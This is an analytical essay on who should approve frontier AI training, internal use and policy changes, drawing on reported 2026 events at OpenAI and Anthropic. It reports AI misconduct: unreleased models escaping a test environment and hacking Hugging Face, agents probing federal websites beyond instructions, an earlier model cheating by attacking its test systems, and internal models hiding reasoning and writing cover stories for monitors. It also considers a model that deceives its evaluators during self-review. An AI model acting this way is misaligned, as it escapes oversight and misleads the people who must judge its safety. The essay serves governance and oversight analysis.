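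The company has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps growing. Since November it has had public shareholders as well. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei saying on the first day of trading that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters reported before the sale, a 5 percent fall in the share price would cost the owners $75 billion, more than four times that quarter's revenue. The trustees would not lose money if the price fell, but most of the people they would need to persuade probably would lose some.

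## Thresholds crossed during training

If a model crosses a capability threshold partway through training, the company has to decide what to do while the run is still going and nobody fully understands the unfinished model. A board deciding whether to block a release knows more, because the model is finished and the company has tested it. A threshold crossed during training is the hardest case for an approval rule. The dangerous model already exists, the company has already spent much of the money, and stopping the run leaves the latest checkpoint on the company's servers, where someone could still steal it.

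### Why it is harder to refuse halfway

Suppose a run costs $1 billion, the finished model would be worth $1.5 billion, and building it would cause $600 million of harm on average. An approver who counts all the harm should refuse, because the run would lose $100 million overall. But the executives expect a harmless model and start the run themselves. They learn the true risk and go to the board only after spending $900 million.

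Finishing now costs another $100 million. Stopping also prevents less harm than it would have at the start, because the existing checkpoint could already cause some of that harm. If that part is $200 million, finishing adds $400 million of harm. Finishing is therefore better than stopping by 1,500 − 100 − 400 = $1,000 million, and the board should approve a run it should have refused at the start.

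Finishing still looks better to the board when it ignores the $900 million already spent, so this isn't the sunk cost fallacy. A board that first hears of a run when it crosses the threshold has much less of a real choice than it would have had earlier. The company can protect that choice by agreeing before the run which results will stop it, and by letting someone who doesn't profit from finishing enforce the agreement.

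Testing an unfinished model can also be dangerous. To learn whether a model can attack computers, testers have to give it tools and something to attack, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI chose the level of protection for a test by guessing at the ability that the test was supposed to measure, so its safeguards had the same circularity as outcome-dependent approval.

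### Astra, from first doubts to release

Astra was not involved in the July incident, but the incident interrupted its training. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from working in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered some of Astra's training.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It published this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The company also told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official described the delay as voluntary. By August 18, some of Astra's training and tests met the requirements,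 but a significant amount of work was still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which seems the right order, since the company needed that work to decide whether the rest could restart.

OpenAI restarted its large RL run on August 28 and announced its formal finding on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because a model can do well on a public test if it saw the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to start reporting to the software's maintainers. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways to break into both.

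The Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a small number of targets, and it erred on the side of caution.

OpenAI required safeguards against malicious users and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for, which could happen inside the company as well as after release. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI added separate filters and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. To test for unrequested harmful actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to cheat, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56 percent of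 the tests.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but there is some reason to doubt how well this works. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, mention that Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI itself warned that monitoring can't replace a well-behaved model.

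On September 1, OpenAI announced that it judged the safeguards sufficient and would release Astra "soon". By September 11, Siddiqui (2026) was describing the launch in the past tense in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which gives some idea of what a longer delay would have cost.

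| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| July | Pause some frontier RL for two weeks | OpenAI names no one |
| August 6–7 | Conclude that Critical ability is possible, and pause some work on Astra | OpenAI names no one |
| August 28 | Restart the large RL run | OpenAI names no one |
| September 1 | Find that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI names no one; its framework has the SAG assess and leadership decide |
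| By September 11 | Release Astra | Leadership, if OpenAI followed its framework |

The most important gap concerns the August 28 restart, because restarting was the decision to make the models more capable. A reader can't tell whether the chief executive approved the restart, the SAG recommended it, or the board's Safety and Security Committee knew about it beforehand.

OpenAI announced no further delay because of its formal finding. It had already delayed while it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and by September 1 it was ready to release the model. This is arguably the right way to use a threshold, since the company treated a possible crossing as a real one and prepared early. But suppose OpenAI's framework had required the board's consent only for Critical models. In the 25 days between August 7 and September 1, the executives could have made every decision themselves,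 including the restart, because the finding was not yet formal. If crossing a threshold changes who must approve decisions about a model, that change must take effect as soon as the company is unsure whether the model has crossed it.

### Safety documentation before a run continues

On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need more pauses in future. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the company abandoned one run after a separate incident on September 20 and planned to start a new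 one with more alignment training.

Confidence is a weak condition for restarting, because people who want to restart can usually find reasons to be confident. Three days later, OpenAI published more specific guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argue that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. One difficulty is that a safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

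*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure in detail. Staff make a safety case explaining how they will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the people running the training have to respond. The research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. The company should also have a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

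This avoids the circularity of A(c) because the same people review every frontier run, however capable they expect the model to be. Someone still has to decide which runs count as "frontier", but they can do that before the run starts.

The three vetoes are less independent than they look, because all three reviewers work for the company, two of them lead research, and all three read the same document. An error in that document could easily mislead them all. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto. The guidelines give the SSC access to the documentation and give auditors enough access to check it, but this is much weaker than a right of consent.

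Much therefore depends on the dissent report and on whether its author feels safe writing it. Korbak and colleagues worry that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, but they dispute this. Speaking up may also not be enough. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives about weak security months before the July incident. The executives replied that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

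David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, blames the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He may well be right, but the guidelines would at least have made those emails harder to ignore. The training team would have had to answer the objection in writing, and the head of safety could have used it as grounds for a veto. The guidelines also hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which might change the culture a little. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

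OpenAI said in its November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that it had stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to work on safety and security, and that this had put it at some disadvantage against its rivals. It was probably referring to the September pause. Pausing tests makes sense if they are dangerous, but the company then stops collecting some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to restart. In August it had kept smaller tests running for that reason. The post also proposes a series of shared thresholds, at each of which developers would show that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that an agreement would still have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

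### Anthropic's delay before training

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

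A delay at this point avoids most of the difficulties of stopping halfway, because there is no checkpoint to steal and the company can still cancel without throwing away a nearly finished model. However, the company knows less about the model it is delaying. Anthropic could still improve its security, because stronger protection for the weights is useful however capable the model turns out to be, but it couldn't yet test whether its alignment work had succeeded.

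The delay also departed from Anthropic's position in August, when it said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei announced the November delay, but it isn't clear who ordered it or who will decide that the preparations are good enough. If the same executives do both, they can end the delay at their own discretion, just as they began it.

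### Staged approval in drug trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem, because they can't be sure how dangerous a dose of a new drug is until people have taken it. In the "3+3" design, long common in early cancer trials, doctors give a low dose to three patients and watch them for a set period, often several weeks. If all three avoid serious harm, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one suffers serious harm, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if all three of the new patients avoid serious harm. If two or more patients at a dose suffer serious harm, the doctors stop raising the dose.

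Let p be the share of patients whom a dose seriously harms. The dose passes if the first three patients stay well, which has probability (1 − p)³. It also passes if exactly one of them suffers harm and the next three stay well, which has probability 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. For a dose that harms 30 percent of patients, the total is

0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 ≈ 0.494.

Such a dose therefore passes about 49 percent of the time.

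| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Doctors can live with this error rate partly because they test the next dose separately. If the next dose harms 50 percent of patients, the chance that both doses pass is only about 8 percent. But this works only if the steps are small, since a big jump could take patients from a dose that seems fine to one that kills them. An AI company can choose how much training to do between checkpoints, but not how much ability the model gains from it.

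AI testers have a big advantage over doctors testing a drug dose because they can run a test thousands of times. If three patients take a dose without serious harm, it could still harm as many as 63 percent of patients, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For larger samples, the upper limit after n clean results is roughly 3/n. If OpenAI gave Astra 300 opportunities to cheat and it took none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would matter a lot for a model that performs millions of tasks. More tests would lower that limit, but they wouldn't help if Astra behaved better because it recognised the tests. Doctors don't have this problem when they measure a drug's effect on the liver.

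The wait between volunteers matters as much as the number of volunteers. In a 2006 London trial of the drug TGN1412, doctors dosed six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart, and all six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited a few hours after the first man, they could have spared the other five. European regulators later advised leaving a gap between the first volunteers.

If a company keeps training a model while testing it, the model may cross a threshold before the results arrive. Suppose a model could gain up to 2 points a week on a scale of dangerous ability. The company takes a checkpoint every three weeks and needs two weeks to test it. If a checkpoint fails, the company finds out five weeks after it took the last checkpoint that passed, and the model may have gained 10 points since then. To be sure of stopping in time, the company has to treat any model within 10 points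 of the threshold as a possible crossing. If training pauses during each test, a margin of 6 points is enough, because the model trains for only three weeks between checkpoints. Both margins depend on the estimate of 2 points a week, which could be too low if abilities improve suddenly during RL.

Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the company funding the trial. They compare interim results, which the company usually can't see, with stopping limits that everyone agreed on beforehand. The committee normally recommends rather than decides, but a company that ignored its warning about patients' safety would have a hard time justifying that to regulators.

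A committee like this could help an AI company by counting every test, including failed ones. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous checkpoint 49 percent of the time, as the 3+3 design does with a dose that harms 30 percent of patients. If the staff can repeat a failed test up to twice and report any pass, the checkpoint will be cleared about 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.506³). The staff needn't be dishonest, since someone can nearly always find a plausible flaw in the first test. An independent committee could insist on seeing all three results. It would also find it easier to enforce the agreed limits when finishing the run looks more attractive, because its members would gain nothing from the finished model.

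A committee can't react in minutes, so it couldn't replace OpenAI's automatic pauses. It would be better suited to deciding whether a paused run should start again.

### Four choices at a checkpoint

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies commonly set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. At a checkpoint, though, a company can continue training, continue under limits, pause the run or delete the model. Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others, so different people should control them.

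| Choice | Who should be able to make it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Executives if the forecast risk is low; otherwise the higher approver | The next checkpoint may be harder to refuse |
| Continue under limits | The heads of safety and security set the limits | The training team gradually loosens them |
| Hold | Any one of the safety, security or research leads, an automatic alarm, or an independent committee | The model remains a target for theft |
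| Delete | The board, on the advice of safety and security staff | The company destroys evidence it needs |

Before training continues past a checkpoint, the company can use what it learned there to update its forecast of the chance of crossing the threshold. This makes the forecast rule more accurate but also creates a loophole. Suppose the board has to approve any step with more than a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold. Executives could divide a run into ten stretches with a 2 percent chance each and never involve the board, although the chance of a crossing somewhere in the run would be about 18 percent. The forecast should therefore cover the whole remaining run, even if the company plans to stop and test along the way.

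Limits let a company keep learning about a model without making it much more dangerous. OpenAI used this approach with its smaller runs in August. The training team should be free to tighten the limits but should need the consent of safety and security staff to loosen them.

A hold should be easy to start, but it should also have a review date and a named person or body who can end it. Otherwise a run may stay paused for months after the danger has passed, or restart because everyone assumes someone else has approved it. If the hold began because of a possible threshold crossing, the higher approver should decide whether to restart the run, even if nobody has confirmed the crossing.

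Deletion is the only choice that removes the checkpoint, and the only one the company can't undo. The best argument for it is that a stored model could be stolen, and later executives may be tempted to finish training it. But investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's September guidelines let staff request samples from a misaligned model during an investigation, which requires keeping the model for a while. In most cases it would make sense to lock the weights away and delete them after the investigation. If theft were imminent, security staff should be able to delete them immediately.

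Deleting the weights doesn't remove everything the model has left behind. It may already have written training data for another model or graded another model's answers. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines therefore ask companies to make every such use easy to trace, so that they can remove the effects if necessary. A company has to keep these records from the start of the run, because it probably can't reconstruct them later.

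## Internal use before release

Once a model's training ends, staff start using it in their daily work. By the time anyone decides whether to release it, it may have written much of the software that will train its successor. If an approver blocks the release, customers don't get the model, but the company still has everything the model has already contributed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic estimated a much smaller speedup, less than double, for its research as a whole.

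Suppose a company finishes Model A in January and plans to release it in April. Staff who use A work 1.5 times as fast, so in those three months they make as much progress towards Model B as they would have made in four and a half months without A. If the board blocks A's release in April, the company keeps that progress. If the company never meant to release A, as with the internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2, the board never gets to decide on a release.

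### Review before internal deployment

Some companies have therefore added a check before staff start using a model. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment. Earlier that year, the company tried a short version, setting aside 24 hours to check an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before giving staff wide access. The main worry was that the model might damage the company's own systems. A day is long enough for automated tests but far too short for slower studies with human experts. Under the company's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve deployment plans, so they are presumably the people who can refuse.

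Reviewers at this stage have to decide without some of the best evidence, because a company learns a lot about a model from staff who work with it every day. The company could address this by widening access in steps. A dozen people might use the model on isolated computers for a week, then a few hundred under close monitoring. The model would be able to change the code that trains other models only after that. Someone would have to approve each step based on the results of the previous one. Anthropic is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its sensitive models, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). These clusters would make the early steps easier to enforce.

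The best trigger for the review would be the access a model is about to get, rather than a finding that it is dangerous. Nobody can be sure in advance how capable a model is, but the company decides whether the model can reach the internet or edit research code, so it always knows whether a review is due.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if a model it uses internally is significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. Without this rule, the public might never hear about a dangerous model kept internal. But the rule only requires disclosure, so staff can use the model before the analysis is published, and the company judges what counts as "significantly riskier". Readers also have to trust what it publishes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the August report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst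 of it".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. However, a model at the High level does not need safeguards against misuse until OpenAI releases it, so a model that is never released could avoid some requirements. The September 2026 guidelines narrow this gap because they apply to the training run whether or not the model is released.

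In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This is closer to approval than Anthropic's 30-day rule, because the review happens before the model is used. It still depends on someone finding that the model has reached the threshold, and on what counts as "large-scale". Twenty researchers with a very capable model and plenty of computing power might speed up the development of its successor more than thousands of staff who use it to write emails.

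### A 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a "first small step" towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry and that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period.

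In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day waits. He supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that the wait for each generation halts progress completely. The company would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous. He would welcome three extra months if the only alternative were full speed, but Anthropic could also abandon the project.

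Even 84 days is probably too many, because staff keep working with the previous model during the wait. Let s₁ be the speed of research with the old model and s₂ the speed with the new one. A wait of w days then delays research by

w × (1 − s₁/s₂) days.

If research is 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, staff do two-thirds as much work during the wait as they would with the new one. A 14-day wait therefore delays their research by about 4.7 days. Over six generations, the delays add up to 28 days, a third of Häggström's figure.

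| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The developer loses little by waiting when the new model is only slightly better, and much more when it is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to study it. The wait works without anyone having to forecast the size of the improvement.

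The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a far more detailed simulation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

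Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company has not paused its smaller research projects, and Amodei expects these to make up some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it. So although the 14-day wait sounds like the smaller concession, it could matter more, provided Anthropic keeps repeating it.

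Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a long wait for everyone but won't adopt one alone. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The two therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the current course is, and choosing a waiting period won't resolve that disagreement.

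The argument from competition is weaker on the question of how long to wait. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days that competitors don't match would set Anthropic back 20 to 30 days per generation. In a close race, Anthropic could lose its place after several generations. But a 30-day wait would set it back only about five days more per generation than a 14-day one. That seems acceptable for a company that has just agreed to a delay of at least six weeks.

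A 30-day wait would also fit better with the rule on disclosure. Suppose staff start using a model on the day its training ends, and Anthropic recognises at once that it is significantly riskier than its predecessors. The model can start helping to build its successor on day 15, but the company doesn't have to publish its analysis until day 30. Anthropic could fix this by keeping the wait in place until it has published the analysis.

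The more basic weakness is that nobody has to approve anything on day 15. Unless someone steps in, the wait ends on schedule whatever researchers find. Slashdot reports Amodei's view that even a short wait gives them more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one, and that is true. The wait would become a real check if the board, or an evaluator with access to the model, could extend it during those two weeks.

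Two weeks would be enough for some of this work. METR's ten business days of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 would just fit, but its 11-week assessment of Anthropic's research would need the longer wait that Amodei recommends. An evaluator could use the 14 days to look for reasons to extend the wait, and take longer if it found any.

The wording leaves other gaps. The 14 days begin after training, so the wait doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that staff use while the run continues. Staff may also use the new model for safety research, some of which makes models more capable. For example, Anthropic is cleaning up its RL training tasks to improve alignment, but better tasks may also train a stronger model. A strict ban would hold back useful safety work, so it would be more practical for Anthropic to log what the new model does during the wait and let someone outside the research teams inspect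 the log.

### Keeping models inside the company

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). Some headline writers confused this pause with the pretraining delay. The delay postpones models that don't exist yet, while the release pause keeps finished models inside the company, where staff can continue using them after any 14-day wait has ended.

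*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that shareholders won't punish every delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves may slow the next model more than the release pause does, since those people would otherwise have been working on it.

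Pausing a model's release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also removes the kind of public evidence that METR used in reviewing Claude Opus 4.6. Approvers then depend more on the company's own account, even though the model may be the company's most capable.

Six days before the announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate among staff about whether to make such pauses permanent. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones that were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. A third possibility was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and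 sell only narrower products based on them, in areas such as science or mathematics.

When a model is used only internally, there are fewer users to watch, criminals can't buy access, and the company can shut the model down without cutting off customers. This approach makes most sense if the main danger is misuse by outsiders. It offers much less protection from a model that acts against its developers' wishes, because the model is then working inside the organisation whose systems it could damage most. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the lack of a public release didn't protect the victims.

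An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company accepted that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but this doesn't address the worry about internal use.

Keeping the strongest models inside two or three companies could also concentrate power. Only those companies could use the models for research, business or politics, and their advantage over everyone else may grow with each generation. A board that approved each step for safety reasons could permit this without considering it. A company should therefore need the same approval before deciding to keep a frontier model to itself indefinitely as it would before releasing one, and the approver should consider what the company plans to use the model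 for.

### When the model writes the evidence

Staff use these models for research and analysis, so the models also produce some of the evidence that approvals depend on. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, it has probably written some of the code that runs and scores its tests. Claude was involved more directly in the August Risk Report, where it reviewed the misalignment assessment. In that assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios.

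A review like this can be useful because Claude can read a 186-page report in minutes and look for sums that don't add up, unsupported claims, or a table that contradicts the text. A person can check any error it reports without having to trust Claude. A review that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

Suppose an assessment has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and Claude catches 70 percent of serious flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

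(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11 percent.

That is a worthwhile improvement for a few minutes' work. But suppose the possible flaw is that Claude has been deceiving its testers, and that a model that did this would also hide it in a review. Claude would then report nothing whether or not the flaw existed, so the chance would stay at 30 percent. The review is therefore least informative about deception, the flaw that a misalignment assessment most needs to rule out.

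Mills reports, citing people familiar with the tests, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Nothing suggests that Claude did so in its review of the August report, but a reader can't rule it out from the review alone.

Staff can measure part of the problem by giving Claude a draft with 40 planted errors, 20 that make Claude look safer than it is and 20 that make it look more dangerous. If Claude finds 16 of the errors that make it look dangerous but only 8 of those that make it look safe, it is a biased reviewer, whatever the cause. Equal scores would be mildly reassuring, though a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently when the errors are real.

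Random checks by people are harder to get around, because Claude can't know in advance which records they will pick. Suppose the assessment relies on 10,000 records of Claude's behaviour, which Claude has sorted into harmless and worrying ones. If people reread 300 randomly chosen records from the harmless pile and find no mistakes, at most about 1 percent of that pile is likely to be wrong. This only works if they choose from the original logs, Claude can't edit those logs, and the reviewers are good enough to spot misbehaviour. Even with an error rate of 1 percent, several dozen serious cases could be missed, so the check works better for common problems than for rare ones.

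Staff could also ask Claude for several reviews and publish only the most favourable one, as they could with repeated tests of a checkpoint. Anthropic should therefore publish the instructions it gave Claude and every review it received. METR set a good example when it published its original review of the February Risk Report alongside an updated one, written in anticipation of changes to the report, and recommended that people read the original.

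None of this replaces outside reviewers who can see the underlying material. Anthropic had an internal stress-testing team and METR examine its 2025 pilot risk report. Both could read everything removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the removals were appropriate. For its review of the February report, METR also received a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If a report relies on Claude's work, outside reviewers would also need a list of the analyses Claude produced and the raw data behind them. They could then redo the few analyses that the approval most depended on, preferably without using Claude.

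## Changing the rule while a decision is pending

Better evidence helps less if the company can change the rule for using it. Suppose a model scores 102 on a scale of dangerous ability, and the company's policy requires the board's consent for any model above 100. The executives expect the board to refuse. If they can raise the threshold to 105, they can avoid asking. The change would also exempt later models that score 105 or below, whereas a refusal would have stopped only this one.

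Executives who want to avoid the board can also redefine what counts as a crossing, weaken the safeguards that a crossing requires, or stop tracking a type of risk.

An approval rule is only about as strong as the procedure for amending it. Suppose a board would refuse a risky release 70 percent of the time, but would refuse a change to the rule's wording only 20 percent of the time, because the change looks technical and nobody mentions a particular model. If the two decisions were independent, executives who tried the amendment first, and asked for consent only if it failed, would fail at both 14 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.7). A board that had just refused an amendment would probably be more suspicious of the release, but the executives still could not fail at both more than 20 percent of the time, because the amendment fails only that often.

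Companies need to amend their policies because tests go out of date, and a company that could never revise its thresholds would still be applying guesses from 2023 to the models of 2026. An amendment becomes dangerous when the people proposing it know which pending decision it will affect.

### Who can amend the policies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, changes to the framework follow the same process as releases. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can only reverse the decision afterwards. The person who approves a release can therefore also change the conditions for approving it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but sets no notice period for changes.

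Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, but they need approval from the board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version "prior to or on" the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. It must also record what changed, so outsiders can trace the policy's history.

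The trust is consulted on changes to the policy but cannot veto them. The company needs the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers and whenever a marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision. But the board could delete both rights from the policy after hearing the trust's objections. The trust could then replace some directors, though probably not before the next release.

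### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The policy has changed eight times since September 2023. These are the main changes that bear on when Anthropic may go ahead and who checks its reasoning:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if the safeguards for the next level of ability aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A rival's weaker safeguards can justify lowering Anthropic's own. A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently now prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards |
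| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each level before it develops models at the level below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause ends, and some future safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and says it may pause even where it has not promised to |
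| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research doesn't cross its threshold if AI merely keeps progress from slowing |

Anthropic widened the exception to its promise before dropping the promise altogether. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in a case such as a reckless "bad actor" being about to cause a global catastrophe, if AI could help with the defence. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to act. The promise therefore already depended on what rivals did, but many people took it to be binding,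 and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with three sets of statements. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including securing model weights against most state hackers. The third, in an appendix, sets out what Anthropic will do if its competitors behave in certain ways.

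Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, but GovAI points out that it reversed the default for future ones. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time.

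Version 3.0 also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic can revise. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. That principle should apply to amendments generally, but Anthropic has promised only to try to follow it, and only for the roadmap.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

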